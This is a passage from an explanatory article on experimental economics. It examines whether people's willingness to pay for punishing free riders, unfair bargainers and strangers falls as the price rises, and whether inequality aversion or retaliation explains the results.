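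Nikiforakis and Normann's players bought fewer points at the three lower prices than at the highest. If they had bought 230 at every price, they would have done 460, 690 and 920 units of damage at the lower prices, far more than they did. But this does not prove that they were responding to the price, because players who bought four points against every free rider they saw would also have bought fewer in total as free riders became rarer. To tell a response to price from a fixed habit, an experimenter has to compare decisions about similar offences, and count points and expenditure as well as damage.

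### Varying the cost and the damage separately

Egas and Riedl varied both how much a punishment point cost the punisher and how much it took from the target. They recruited participants over the internet, reaching well beyond the usual student subjects, and put them in groups of three.

If both numbers change in proportion, the size of a point changes but the price doesn't. For example, the price is 1 whether a punisher pays 1 unit to remove 1 or 3 units to remove 3. The table shows how much damage four imaginary punishers would do under different combinations. The last is the person from the first section, who values the first unit of damage at 1.25, the second at 1.15, and so on.

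| Punisher | Pay 1 to remove 1 (price 1) | Pay 3 to remove 3 (price 1) | Pay 1 to remove 3 (price 1/3) | Pay 3 to remove 1 (price 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always buys 4 points | 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Always spends 12 units | 12 | 12 | 36 | 4 |
| Always removes 12 units | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Weighs each unit of damage against its cost | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

Comparing the two combinations with a price of 1 reveals the punisher who always buys four points, because the damage triples while the price stays the same. The punisher who always spends 12 units goes undetected, because that expenditure is the same in every column.

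Egas and Riedl found that how much people punished depended strongly on the price. This is evidence against people buying a fixed number of points out of habit, because the damage would then depend only on how much each point removed. An earlier version of the study, *The Economics of Altruistic Punishment and the Demise of Cooperation* (2005), describes the decision to punish as a mixture of emotion and weighing costs and benefits. Cooperation survived only when punishment cost the punisher little and did a lot of damage to the target.

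They trace the effect on cooperation to the amount of free riding that goes unpunished. A small shortfall in someone's contribution may annoy people, but not enough for them to pay to punish it. Anderson and Putterman's estimates suggest that a price increase of about 20 cents offsets each extra dollar of shortfall. At that rate, raising the price from 0.30 to 1.20 would let a player fall about 4.5 dollars further behind before the same person punished them, in a game where nobody could contribute more than 10.

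A high threshold for punishment can undermine cooperation gradually. Suppose that players in Nikiforakis and Normann's game do not punish shortfalls of up to 5 units. A player who contributes 5 units less than the others then gains 3 units. If everyone does this, the average falls by 5 units and nobody stands out, so each player can do the same in the next round. Each such step leaves all four players 3 units worse off. Contributions could fall from 20 to zero in four steps without any punishment. An observer who looked only at the punishment data might conclude that the players were unwilling to punish, even though they would have punished a larger shortfall.

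This account assumes that players adjust to one another, and *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* offers some evidence that they do. It analyses five versions of an experiment with different punishment rules. In all of them, players changed their contributions in response to what others had given, and the strength of this response depended on the cost and impact of punishment. A change in price can therefore spread within a group through people who have neither punished anyone nor been punished.

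### Larger groups

Experimenters can also change the price without intending to. Carpenter tested in another experiment whether people punish less in larger groups, where each can leave the job to someone else. He found some evidence that individuals punished less in groups of ten than in groups of five, but the larger number of potential punishers mostly made up for it. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* (Xu, Cadsby and colleagues, 2011) reports that the economist Marco Casari noticed a unit of spending did more damage in the larger groups. Punishment was therefore cheaper in those groups, which could have hidden part of the tendency to leave it to others.

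Xu and colleagues kept the price at 1/3 in groups of 4 and 40, using 560 students at Zhejiang University. In the small groups, each token contributed to the shared account gave every member 0.4 tokens. Half of the large groups had the same rule, so a contributed token produced 16 tokens for the group instead of 1.6. In the other large groups, each member received 0.04 tokens, which kept the total at 1.6.

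Players spent significantly more per person on punishment in the large groups with the higher return than in either of the other versions. Punishment also raised contributions there about as much as it did in the small groups. Although the price of punishment was the same, holding back a token was a worse offence in these groups because it cost the other members far more.

The exchange rate may also have contributed. To keep cash earnings comparable, Xu and colleagues exchanged 21 tokens for one yuan in the small groups but 150 tokens in the large groups with the higher return. The price of punishment was still 1/3, since the punisher's cost and the target's loss shrank equally in cash terms, but each token spent on punishment cost the punisher only about a seventh as much money. If their spending figures are in tokens, as the rest of the game is, some of the extra spending may reflect the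 lower value of each token.

In a large group, the price of changing someone's behaviour can also vary even when the price of damage is constant. Xu and colleagues give the example of thirty contributors who each buy one punishment point against one of ten free riders. If the contributors could coordinate, each free rider would receive three points, as in a group with three contributors and one free rider. Without coordination, some free riders will receive more points than it takes to change their behaviour and others will receive none.

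### Punishment that may not happen

Uncertain enforcement lowers the damage a punisher can expect to do with each point. Whether this raises the price of punishment depends on who pays when the punishment fails.

Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, tested this with 96 people who played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each point cost 1 unit and removed 3. In one version the punishment always took effect, while in the others it did so with a probability of 80 or 20 per cent, which Sousa decided by drawing a numbered ball from a bingo cage. Players paid for their points only if the punishment took effect. With a 20 per cent chance of enforcement, a point therefore cost 0.2 units on average and removed 0.6:

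expected price = (0.2 × 1) ÷ (0.2 × 3) = 1/3

The price was the same in all three versions. If punishers had paid whether or not the punishment took effect, the expected price would have been 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, five times as high.

Average contributions were 13.20 units out of 20 with certain enforcement, 12.67 with an 80 per cent chance and 6.82 with a 20 per cent chance. Contributions can therefore fall sharply even when punishment becomes no more expensive for the punisher, because free riders respond to what they expect to lose. In Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, a lower price also meant that each punishment point cost the target more, so the results do not show how much of the rise in contributions came from the lower price and how much from the harsher punishment.

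Players in Sousa's experiment also changed how much they tried to punish, even though the price was constant. In the first round, they assigned an average of 2.19 points when enforcement was certain, 1.41 when it had an 80 per cent chance, and 1.53 when it had a 20 per cent chance. Sousa suggests that they saw less value in an early warning that might never arrive. In later rounds, players assigned more points to people who had previously escaped punishment by luck. They could do this because, unlike in Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, they could recognise one another from round to round.

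Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022) found in *The cost of noise* that as punishment became more random, contributions fell and players put more effort into punishing. The fall in contributions suggests that players punished more because they were angry about the increased free riding. Without the contribution figures, it would look as though they wanted more punishment because it had become less reliable.

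## Does price matter in the same way in bargaining, for bystanders and without provocation?

Outside public goods games, people also tend to punish less when it costs them more, but there is less evidence for this. In the bargaining experiment that comes closest to changing only the cost, players punished less as the cost rose. When people could pay to destroy the winnings of someone who had done nothing wrong, they hardly responded to prices of up to 0.10, but did about 44 per cent less damage at 0.25. Few experiments vary the price for bystanders, and one of them found that women responded strongly to it and men hardly at all.

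### Refusing an offer as a purchase of punishment

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Carpenter notes that responders refuse nearly all small offers, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. The reason they give most often is retaliation against greed.

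A refusal is therefore a purchase of punishment. Turning down 2 units out of 10 costs the responder 2 and destroys the proposer's 8, so the price is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. In general:

price = offer ÷ (total − offer)

| Offer out of 10 | Cost of refusing | Damage to the proposer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

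A higher offer costs the responder more to refuse, but it is also a smaller offence, so the fall in refusals as offers rise is not clear evidence of a falling demand curve. Zwick and Chen (1998) point out in *What Price Fairness?* that people may refuse small offers because they find them more unfair, or because refusing does more damage, rather than because refusing is cheap. For example, in a game with whole-number offers, a responder who refuses anything below 3 as an insult, whatever it costs, makes the same choices as one who will pay up to 0.30 per unit of damage and does not care how insulting the offer is.

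Changing the size of the sum does not solve the problem, because the price stays the same. Refusing 20 out of 100 costs ten times as much as refusing 2 out of 10 but also does ten times the damage, so the price is 0.25 in both cases. Zwick and Chen cite a conjecture by the economist Lester Telser that demanding fairness becomes more expensive as the sum grows, so responders should settle for a smaller share. Most experiments with larger sums found no such effect, although a few found that responders became somewhat more willing to accept a low share. Since the price did not change, these results do not show that responders ignore it.

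In Suleiman's *Expectations and fairness in a modified Ultimatum game* (1996), refusal multiplies both players' shares by a discount factor instead of wiping them out. With a factor of 0.5, a responder who refuses 2 out of 10 still gets 1 and the proposer still gets 4. Refusing costs the responder 1 and the proposer 4, so the price is again 0.25. Because the cost and the damage shrink in proportion, this game cannot show how people respond to price either.

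Another limitation is that an ordinary responder can buy only all of the punishment or none of it. *What Do Bargainers' Preferences Look Like?* (Andreoni, Castillo and Petrie, 2003) addressed this by also letting responders shrink the total by degrees, with the two shares kept in proportion. A responder offered 2 out of 10 could, for example, shrink the total to 6, leaving 1.2 for themselves and 4.8 for the proposer. This costs the responder 0.8 and takes 3.2 from the proposer, at the usual price of 0.25.

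About half of the participants cared only about money and would buy no punishment at any price, so an average demand curve combines their zeros with the choices of people who want to punish. The other half showed a preference for fairness. Andreoni and colleagues describe the bargainers' preferences as "convex and regular", meaning roughly that people made consistent trade-offs and tended to prefer compromises to extremes. In a later paper, *Revealing Preferences for Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (2009), they used choices from similar games to estimate how responders valued their own and the proposer's money, and successfully predicted behaviour in ordinary ultimatum games. A refusal can therefore come from someone who weighs costs but has no milder option. In both papers the price depends on the offer, so neither separates the effect of price from that of provocation.

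### Bargaining with a separate charge for refusal

Zwick and Chen directly varied the cost of refusing an offer. In their experiment, 302 people, mostly business students in Hong Kong, bargained in pairs over 50 Hong Kong dollars. The players took turns making offers, and every refusal cost both players a fixed fee. One player in each pair had a much higher fee than the other and was therefore in a weaker position. According to standard game theory, the player with the lower fee should get nearly everything, and the exact size of the fees should hardly matter.

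To identify punishment, Zwick and Chen counted how often a player refused an offer and then asked for a split that would leave them with less after the fee. Suppose that after a refusal the weaker player pays a fee of 10 and the stronger player pays 5. The weaker player refuses an offer of 20 and demands an equal split of 25 each. Even if the stronger player agrees at once, the weaker player ends up with 25 − 10 = 15, which is 5 less than the offer. The stronger player ends up with 25 − 5 = 20 instead of 30.

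The table shows how often weaker players did this, in order of the ratio between the two fees. The last column is calculated from Zwick and Chen's counts.

| Weaker player's fee | Stronger player's fee | Ratio | Share of refusals followed by a self-defeating demand | Weaker players who did this at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 33.8% | 18 of 31 |
| 13 | 5 | 2.6 | 31.1% | 14 of 32 |
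| 14.5 | 5 | 2.9 | 7.6% | 7 of 33 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 7.1% | 9 of 28 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 5.3% | 5 of 27 |

Players made fewer self-defeating demands as the ratio rose. Zwick and Chen conclude that demands for fairness are deliberate and depend on what they cost.

Part of the pattern, though, comes from how self-defeating demands were defined. Stronger players with low fees demanded more of the money. When their fee was 0.5, they asked for all 50 dollars in more than a third of their opening demands. A weaker player who refuses an offer of nothing and then demands 25 stands to gain 15 after paying the fee, so the demand does not count as self-defeating, even if the player made it in anger. The same demand does count if the offer was 20, because 15 is less than the player was offered. The low percentages in the bottom two rows may therefore partly reflect harsher offers.

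The top three rows are more convincing because only the weaker player's fee changes between them, and the stronger players' opening demands did not differ detectably. A higher fee also makes more demands count as self-defeating, which should have raised the percentages, but they fell from 33.8 to 7.6. In the example above, where the weaker player refuses 20 and asks for 25, the three fees correspond to prices of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95 per dollar taken from the stronger player.

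Those prices apply only to that example, because the price also depends on how much more the player asks for. The percentages measure how often people punished, not how much damage they did. For both reasons, we cannot use these results to calculate an elasticity comparable to those from public goods games.

The stronger players responded mainly to what punishment would cost them. They demanded less when their own fee was higher, but not detectably more when the weaker player's fee was higher. The free riders in Sousa's study also responded to what they could lose.

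Zwick and Chen also use price to explain why stronger players often got nearly everything in some earlier games with fees for refusal, while proposers who ask for that much in ultimatum games usually fail. The weaker players' fees in those earlier games were 15 or 25 times as high as the stronger players'. In an ultimatum game, refusing a fifth of the money costs the responder only a quarter of what it costs the proposer. The games also differ in other ways. For example, refusing an ultimatum means missing a gain, but a fee comes out of the player's own pocket, which people tend to mind more.

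### Paying to destroy a stranger's winnings

The studies so far all involve someone who has taken too much. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) tested whether people would pay to hurt others who had not treated anyone badly. Its main experiment, at Warwick University, put 116 people in groups of four.

The players first built up winnings over ten rounds of betting. Two received 130 units a round and the other two received 100, and the favoured pair then got a gift of 500. The experimenters chose the favoured players by the alphabetical order of their surnames, and everyone knew this. Before the final stage, the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6. Everyone could then pay once, anonymously, to destroy any amount of anyone's winnings, which Zizzo and Oswald call burning. The price per unit destroyed was 0.02, 0.05, 0.10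 or 0.25, and was the same for everyone in a session.

Most participants (62.5 per cent) burned some of the others' money, and the average player had nearly half of their earnings burned by others. The average player destroyed about 940 units at the three lower prices taken together and 525 at a price of 0.25. The amount burned did not fall detectably as the price rose from 0.02 to 0.10. The share of people who burned anything did not depend on the price, so the drop at 0.25 came from those people destroying less.

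Zizzo and Oswald give more than one set of elasticities. The introduction has a range from −0.07 to −0.9, while the results section has roughly zero up to a price of 0.10, then −0.46 at 0.10 and −1.15 at 0.25. They base the last two on a straight line, for which:

elasticity = slope × price ÷ quantity

The figure for 0.25 is exactly 2.5 times the figure for 0.10, just as the price is. This would be right only if people had burned the same amount at both prices, and they burned much less at 0.25. A rough alternative is to take 940 units as the amount burned at 0.10 and use the logarithmic formula:

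ln(525 ÷ 940) ÷ ln(0.25 ÷ 0.10) ≈ −0.64

This result can be compared with Anderson and Putterman's because both studies measure the price per unit removed and the number of units removed. Anderson and Putterman's averages imply an elasticity of about −0.27 between prices of 0.05 and 0.10, and roughly −0.5 across their lowest set of prices. Demand was inelastic in both experiments, and people responded least to price when punishment was very cheap.

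The flat part of Zizzo and Oswald's curve is still not good evidence that people ignored the price. Destroying 1,000 units, worth £6, cost 12 pence at the lowest price and 60 pence at a price of 0.10, and both amounts may have been too small to put anyone off. Nobody could reduce a player's winnings below zero, so a person willing to destroy all of someone's winnings at a price of 0.10 would have been unable to destroy more at 0.02. Each participant also saw only one price and had no others to compare it with, whereas Anderson and Putterman's participants faced five.

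The data are also noisy. Average burning was significantly lower at a price of 0.25 than at the other prices combined, but a test of whether burning fell steadily as the price rose showed no clear relationship.

Some people may also have burned for free, because the experimenters raised negative balances to zero, which happened to more than a quarter of players. Anyone who expected to lose everything could spend their winnings on burning and be no worse off. Zizzo and Oswald found little sign that players did this. Players who ended up with nothing were about as common among burners as among non-burners, and burners who ended up with nothing burned only slightly more than other burners.

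Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* removed the problem by carrying out the decisions of only one randomly chosen player, so a player whose decision counted could not lose money to anyone else. Almost half of the participants still chose to burn other players' money, and together they chose to destroy about 23 per cent of the others' earnings. Demand remained inelastic up to a price of about 0.22.

Burning still involves some provocation, because players could resent the favoured pair's luck even though that pair had done nothing wrong. Zizzo and Oswald estimated that the disadvantaged players' combined inclination to burn someone's money rose by 1.02 units for each unit the target had received through favouritism, but by only 0.65 for each other unit. For the favoured players, the figures were 0.42 and 0.82. Some favoured players seem to have retaliated in advance. One wrote on a questionnaire that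 the others were bound to "fry" him or her, so it made sense to fry them first. The experiment shows that people will pay to hurt someone who has not misbehaved, but it does not provide a demand curve for burning without any grievance.

### Bystanders

A bystander has lost nothing to the offender, so a desire to get even cannot explain why they punish. Eckel and Grossman (1996), in *The relative price of fairness*, varied what it cost bystanders to act. As Zwick and Chen describe it, each participant chose between sharing a larger sum with someone who had behaved unfairly and a smaller sum with someone who had behaved fairly. Choosing the fair partner cost the participant either $1 or $2. Women's demand was elastic over this range, while men's was highly inelastic.

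Zwick and Chen raise several doubts about this result. Other studies did not find the same difference between men and women. Women might have been less sensitive to price if they had been the victims. Choosing the fair partner also rewards one person as well as punishing another, so the participants may have been paying to do either.

The effect of the reward could also change with the price. Suppose a participant can split $12 equally with the unfair person or $10 equally with the fair one. Choosing the fair person costs the participant $1, takes $6 from the unfair person and gives $5 to the fair one. If the experimenter doubles the cost by cutting the smaller sum to $8, the unfair person still loses $6, but the fair person gets only $4. The participant might then be less willing to choose the fair person because that person's reward has shrunk.

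In this example, the price per dollar of damage rises from 1/6 to 1/3, but Eckel and Grossman's prices are the total amounts given up. Their participants also made a yes-or-no choice and could not vary the damage. The results show whether people were more likely to act when it was cheaper, but the elasticities are not comparable with Anderson and Putterman's −0.5 or Carpenter's −0.79.

Nikiforakis and Mitchell (2013), in *Mixing the Carrots with the Sticks*, separated the two motives by letting unaffected bystanders punish, reward or do both. Bystanders punished substantially less when they could also reward, so how much punishment people want at a given price depends on what other ways they have to express a view.

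Bystanders may also have to pay to find out who deserves punishment. *Non-Strategic Punishment when Monitoring is Costly* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2013) varied this cost for both victims and bystanders, who did not know whether the other player had cooperated unless they checked. Checking costs the same however much damage the punisher then does, while the price of punishment applies to each unit of damage. Someone who pays 2 units to check and 1 unit to remove 3 spends 3 units in total, or 1 per unit of damage. If they remove 12 instead, the average cost falls to 0.50, although each further unit of damage still costs 1/3. Liu and colleagues' comparison of people with language models also used human bystanders.

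In all these experiments, the price is what the punisher personally pays, which can be very different from the total cost to everyone. In *When Punishment Doesn't Pay*, Ouss and Peysakhovich (2015) argue that people treat punishment as a private good, which they buy for the satisfaction, or "cold glow", it gives them. Economic theories of punishment usually start from the costs and benefits to society and the chance of catching offenders. If individuals decide mainly by what they pay and how satisfying punishment feels, their choices need not follow any of these. In the paper's experiments, the amount of punishment people chose could be predictably too high or too low for the group's material welfare.

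Suppose it costs 2 units to take 1 unit from an offender, and 100 people split the cost equally. The person who decides pays only 0.02 per unit of damage, so they may order a lot of punishment even though each unit of damage costs the group 2. If one person pays the whole cost but everyone benefits from the deterrence, that person may buy no punishment, even if a little would leave the group better off.

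## Does a falling demand curve prove that punishment is a preference?

A falling demand curve does not prove that punishment is a preference. The curve would fall if people enjoyed hurting free riders and weighed that enjoyment against the cost, but it could also fall if they chose at random within a budget. Random choice does not fit the laboratory results, so people seem to take the price into account, though the slope does not show why they punish. The best-known suggestion is that they want to reduce inequality, but that cannot explain why some people punish even when it costs them as much as it costs the target.

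### Choices that fit a stable ranking

In economics, having a preference means making choices that fit a stable ranking of the options. The ranking can be selfish, generous or cruel, but it cannot be circular, with tea above coffee, coffee above juice and juice above tea.

Choices from different budgets can reveal a circle like this. Suppose that a punisher can either keep money or spend it on reducing a free rider's earnings, and makes these two choices:

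| Money available | Price | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | keep 2, remove 10 |
| 6 | 1/3 | keep 4, remove 6 |

With 12 units, the punisher kept 2 and removed 10, although keeping 4 and removing 6 would have used only 10 units, so they apparently preferred the first option. With 6 units, they kept 4 and removed 6, although keeping 2 and removing 10 would have used only 5.33 units (2 + 10 ÷ 3). They chose each option when the other was available, so no stable preference can explain both choices.

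Economists say that one option is "revealed preferred" to another if someone chose it when they could have afforded the other. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this to chains of any length. If someone's choices rank A above B, B above C and so on down to Z, they must never choose Z when A would have left them with money to spare. When every budget has fixed prices, choices fit some well-behaved preference if and only if they satisfy GARP.

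*Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) used this test to see whether generosity is a consistent preference. Each of the 176 participants divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous stranger under eight different budgets, or eleven in the last session. A token was worth between one and four points to each person, so giving the stranger one point cost between a quarter of a point and four points.

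Eighteen participants made inconsistent choices, but only three were seriously inconsistent. Andreoni and Miller measured this by how much they would have to shrink the budgets to remove the contradiction, and they treated more than 5 per cent as serious. (The example above would take about 11 per cent.) They also simulated people who chose at random, of whom 78 per cent failed the test with eight budgets and 95 per cent with eleven, so the real participants are very unlikely to have passed by luck. The test needs only a list of budgets and choices, so it can also be used on language models.

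In the last session, 34 participants could also pay to make a stranger poorer. In one case, a participant held 10 tokens and the stranger held 130, and the participant chose a single value for all the tokens, up to 10 cents each. Lowering the value from 10 cents to 6 would cost the participant 40 cents and the stranger $5.20, a price of about 8 cents per dollar taken from the stranger. Eight participants gave up money this way at least once, but a standard preference could explain the choices of only four of them. Eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the strangers had done nothing to be punished for.

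A falling demand curve is much weaker evidence than passing GARP. If a punisher always has 12 units and only the price changes, anything they can afford at a high price is also affordable at a low one. They can then violate GARP only by punishing at one price but not at a lower one. Someone who removed 6 units at a price of 1/3 and 10 units at a price of 1 would have a rising demand curve and still pass. Experiments that vary only the price therefore hardly test whether people are consistent, and the average demand curve can fall even if some individuals are inconsistent.

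The test also assumes that the ranking stays the same from one choice to the next. Anderson and Putterman's participants met different people in every round, so someone who punished only at a high price may have met a worse free rider in that round.

Even perfectly consistent choices would not reveal how people decide. Some of Anderson and Putterman's participants wrote afterwards that they punished only when it was free. This is a simple rule, but someone with a very weak taste for punishment who weighed the cost each time would make the same choices.

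### Choosing at random

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker pointed out that demand curves can fall even if buyers have no preferences at all. Suppose that someone has M units of money, faces a price of p, and picks any affordable amount of damage with equal probability. The most they can do is M ÷ p, so on average they do half of that:

average damage = M ÷ 2p

With 24 units, this person removes an average of 36 units at a price of 1/3 and 12 at a price of 1. Doubling the price always halves the average damage, so the elasticity is −1.

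*A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) shows that the amounts need not be equally likely. Someone who spends a random share of their money, averaging 5 per cent at every price, does much less damage but has the same elasticity. Their average purchases match those of someone with an ordinary, stable preference, so we cannot tell the two apart from averages alone.

Becker's curve falls because people can no longer afford the largest purchases when the price rises. His argument only works for constraints that directly change which options people have, as an essay on the economics website Econlib points out.

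In Anderson and Putterman's experiment, the budget restricted players' choices only at prices above about 0.50. Players had about 15 dollars each after the first stage, and nobody could remove more than the target had, so a player could remove at most about 30 dollars from the other two. At a price of 0.50 per dollar removed, that would cost about 15 dollars, which was all the player had. Below that price, someone choosing damage at random would do the same amount on average at every price. But in the set of prices from 0 to 0.30, average damage fell with each increase in price.

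The budget did limit punishment at the highest prices: at 1.20, a player with 15 dollars could remove at most 12.5 in total. But someone choosing at random would still have removed several dollars from each target, whereas the participants removed an average of 0.38.

Carpenter's elasticity of −0.79 is close enough to −1 that the slope alone does not rule out random choice, but the amounts participants spent do. They earned about 32 units a round before punishment. If they had chosen at random how many whole units to spend, they would have spent everything in about 30 of the 1,080 decisions. They never did, and they spent nothing in 845 decisions.

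Peck's more flexible version could allow for many small purchases, but average spending would then be the same share of income at every price. Spending fell to zero in Carpenter's rising-price sessions and rose with the price in Anderson and Putterman's experiment. People also directed most of their punishment at free riders, which someone choosing at random would have no reason to do.

### A dislike of being behind

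If people are buying something they want, it could be a smaller gap between themselves and the free rider. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed that many people dislike unequal earnings, especially when they are the ones with less. For two people, their model is:

satisfaction = own earnings − a × (amount behind) − b × (amount ahead)

The number *a* measures how much a person dislikes being behind, and *b* how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is no larger than *a* and lies between 0 and 1. For a purely selfish person, both are zero.

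Suppose that the free rider is ahead and the punisher removes one unit at a price of p. The punisher loses p and the free rider loses 1, so the gap narrows by 1 − p. This is worth a × (1 − p) to the punisher, who will therefore punish if:

a × (1 − p) > p, or p < a ÷ (1 + a)

The cut-off price is a ÷ (1 + a). Someone with an a of 1 punishes at any price below 0.5, and someone with an a of 4 punishes at any price below 0.8. The cut-off stays below 1 however large a is.

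Below the cut-off, every unit of damage is equally worthwhile until the two people have the same earnings. After that, more damage would cost money and put the punisher ahead, so they stop. Since each unit narrows the gap by 1 − p, the amount needed to close it is:

damage = gap ÷ (1 − p)

The number of units a punisher must remove to equalize payoffs increases with the price, because a higher price leaves the punisher poorer and they have to bring the free rider down further. Suppose the punisher has 20 units and the free rider has 26. At a price of 0.25 per unit removed, the punisher removes 8 units and pays 2, which leaves both with 18. At a price of 0.50, the punisher removes 12 and pays 6, which leaves both with 14.

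An individual's demand curve in this model therefore rises with the price and then drops to zero at the cut-off. The group average can still fall, because cut-offs differ. Fehr and Schmidt assume, based on which offers people refuse in ultimatum games, that 30 per cent of people have an a of 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4. For a gap of 6 units, this gives:

| Price | Share of people who punish | Damage by each punisher | Average damage |
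|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70% | 8 | 5.6 |
| 0.40 | 40% | 10 | 4.0 |
| 0.60 | 10% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The average falls even though everyone who still punishes does more damage than before.

Zizzo and Oswald found the opposite pattern in their money-burning experiment. The highest price reduced how much people destroyed but not how many of them did so. This is only modest evidence against Fehr and Schmidt's model, because its prediction that damage rises with the price depends on the simplifying assumption that every unit of inequality hurts equally. If large gaps hurt more per unit than small ones, a punisher might close only part of the gap, and would leave more of it open at higher prices.

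### Punishing at a price of 1 or more

The model's prediction for prices of 1 and above does not depend on that simplification. Punishing a free rider leaves the gap unchanged at a price of 1 and widens it at higher prices, so someone who only wanted to avoid being behind would not punish at a price of 1 or more.

Anderson and Putterman tested this with 72 people who each played one round at a price of 1.20. Fourteen of them punished someone, in 23 of 144 decisions. In 17 of those 23, the target had contributed the same as the punisher or less. Anderson and Putterman conclude that punishment in these cases could only create or increase inequality, so reducing inequality cannot have been the main motive for at least some people.

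Taking money from a low contributor doesn't reduce inequality here, even though low contributors earn more, because the punisher pays more than the target loses. Suppose that three players contribute 8, 5 and 2 dollars, and the shared account pays 9 dollars to each. The highest contributor then has 11 dollars and the lowest has 17. If the highest contributor removes 5 dollars from the lowest at a price of 1.20 per dollar removed, they pay 6 dollars. That leaves the punisher with 5 dollars and the target with 12, so the gap between them grows from 6 dollars to 7.

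In the other six cases, the target had contributed more than the punisher and so was poorer. Punishment at 1.20 reduces inequality here because the richer person loses more, but the punisher pays 1.20 to shrink their own lead by only 0.20, which can't be worthwhile when b is less than 1. Counting the third player does not change this. The model therefore rules out all 23 punishments, although with only 14 people involved, a few of them could have been mistakes.

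*Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005) provides stronger evidence. Participants played a game in groups of three in which each person could cooperate or defect. Defectors kept their money and still benefited from the others' cooperation. Participants played only once, so punishment could not bring any later gain. Before learning what the others had done, they decided how much to punish them in each possible case. Removing one unit from a defector cost some participants 0.40 units and others 1 unit.

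| | Price of 0.40 | Price of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators who punished defectors | 50 of 73 (68%) | 28 of 47 (60%) |
| Average damage by those who punished | 8.3 | 8.0 |

At a price of 1, cooperators could not narrow the gap by punishing defectors, but most still punished them. These punishers caused almost as much damage as punishers did at the lower price, so they spent about two and a half times as much. Counting people who did not punish as zero, the elasticity is only about −0.2. Demand responded much less to price than in most public goods experiments, perhaps partly because each person saw only one price.

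Defectors reacted much more strongly to the price. At the lower price, 40 per cent of them punished other defectors and 34 per cent punished cooperators. At a price of 1, only one of the 46 defectors punished anyone. Falk and colleagues suggest that the defectors wanted to increase their lead over others, which punishment can do only when the target loses more than the punisher. If so, a falling curve for the whole group would combine cooperators who hardly reacted to the price with defectors who no longer had a reason to punish at the higher price.

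The experiment also tested a rival model by Bolton and Ockenfels, in which people care about their share of the group's total earnings and not about what any particular person earns. When punishing defectors was at its lower price, punishing a cooperator cost even less, at 0.30 per unit. Someone who only wanted a larger share of the total should therefore have punished cooperators, the cheapest way to reduce other people's earnings. But 45 of the 73 cooperators punished only defectors, and another five punished both.

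Falk and colleagues conclude that retaliation is the main motive for punishing unfairness. Fehr, a co-author, had helped create the inequality model. Weber and colleagues' results support this conclusion, since some of their participants also punished at a price of 1.

The claim by Nikiforakis and Normann that the model predicts no punishment at prices of 1 and 1/2 holds for someone who punishes alone. In their groups of four, the model gives each of the three comparisons a third of the weight, and a lone punisher also falls behind the other contributors, so the cut-off is:

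a ÷ (3 × (1 + a))

The result is always below 1/3. But if all three contributors punish the free rider together, none of them falls behind the others, and Fehr and Schmidt's condition becomes:

p < a ÷ (3 + a − 2b)

With an a of 4 and a b of 0.6, the cut-off is 4 ÷ 5.8, or about 0.69, so three people with these values could punish at a price of 1/2. However, only 10 per cent of people in Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population have an a of 4, and the next-highest value is too low for punishment at that price. Three randomly chosen contributors would all have an a of 4 about once in a thousand times, so the model predicts almost no punishment at 1/2.

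At a price of 1, the condition requires b to be above 1.5, which the model does not allow. Nikiforakis and Normann's players still bought 300 punishment points at this price over ten rounds. This evidence is weaker than Falk and colleagues' because the groups stayed together, so players could have punished to raise later contributions. In the final round, when there were no later contributions to raise, hardly anyone punished at this price.

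### How defenders of the model reply

One defence of the model is that it is a useful approximation. According to Anderson and Putterman, Fehr and Fischbacher accept that it is imperfect but argue that it is good enough for many purposes and easy to work with. Anderson and Putterman agree that their own result does not rule out this use.

Fehr and Schmidt also wanted to explain more than punishment. They were looking for one simple model of why people share fairly in some games and behave selfishly in others. Using the values of a and b they had chosen to fit ultimatum games, they calculated that about 61 per cent of randomly formed groups of four could sustain full cooperation in a public goods game with punishment. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, about 80 per cent of players contributed everything in the final round. Fehr and Schmidt describe this comparison as a rough check, but it suggests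 that the same dislike of inequality could matter in both ultimatum and public goods games.

Another reply is that punishers may not compare themselves with everyone in the group. In a later survey (2006), Fehr and Schmidt write that very little is known about whom people compare themselves with, and that using the whole group is only a first approximation. If a contributor looks only at the free rider, the cut-off in a group of four returns to a ÷ (1 + a). Someone with an a above 1 would then punish at a price of 1/2, even alone. This could explain some of the punishment that Nikiforakis and Normann count against the model, but none of the punishment at a price of 1 or more.

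Other models can explain that punishment by including a preference for retaliation. A punisher who values each unit of damage to a free rider at 1.50 will pay 1.20 for it, whatever happens to the gap. The survey describes a model by Charness and Rabin in which people care less about someone who has behaved badly and may even want to hurt them. Fehr and Schmidt object that the model has too many adjustable parameters to test easily and is almost impossible to apply even to simple games.

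The objection applies to retaliation more generally. If damage can be worth any amount to a punisher, their cut-off price can be anything, and no single purchase can count against the theory. To make the theory testable, a researcher has to say in advance how the value of damage depends on the offence and on how much the target has already lost. The inequality model is less flexible, so a simple experiment at a price of 1 could show where it fails.

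## Who punishes whatever it costs, and can that be reasonable?

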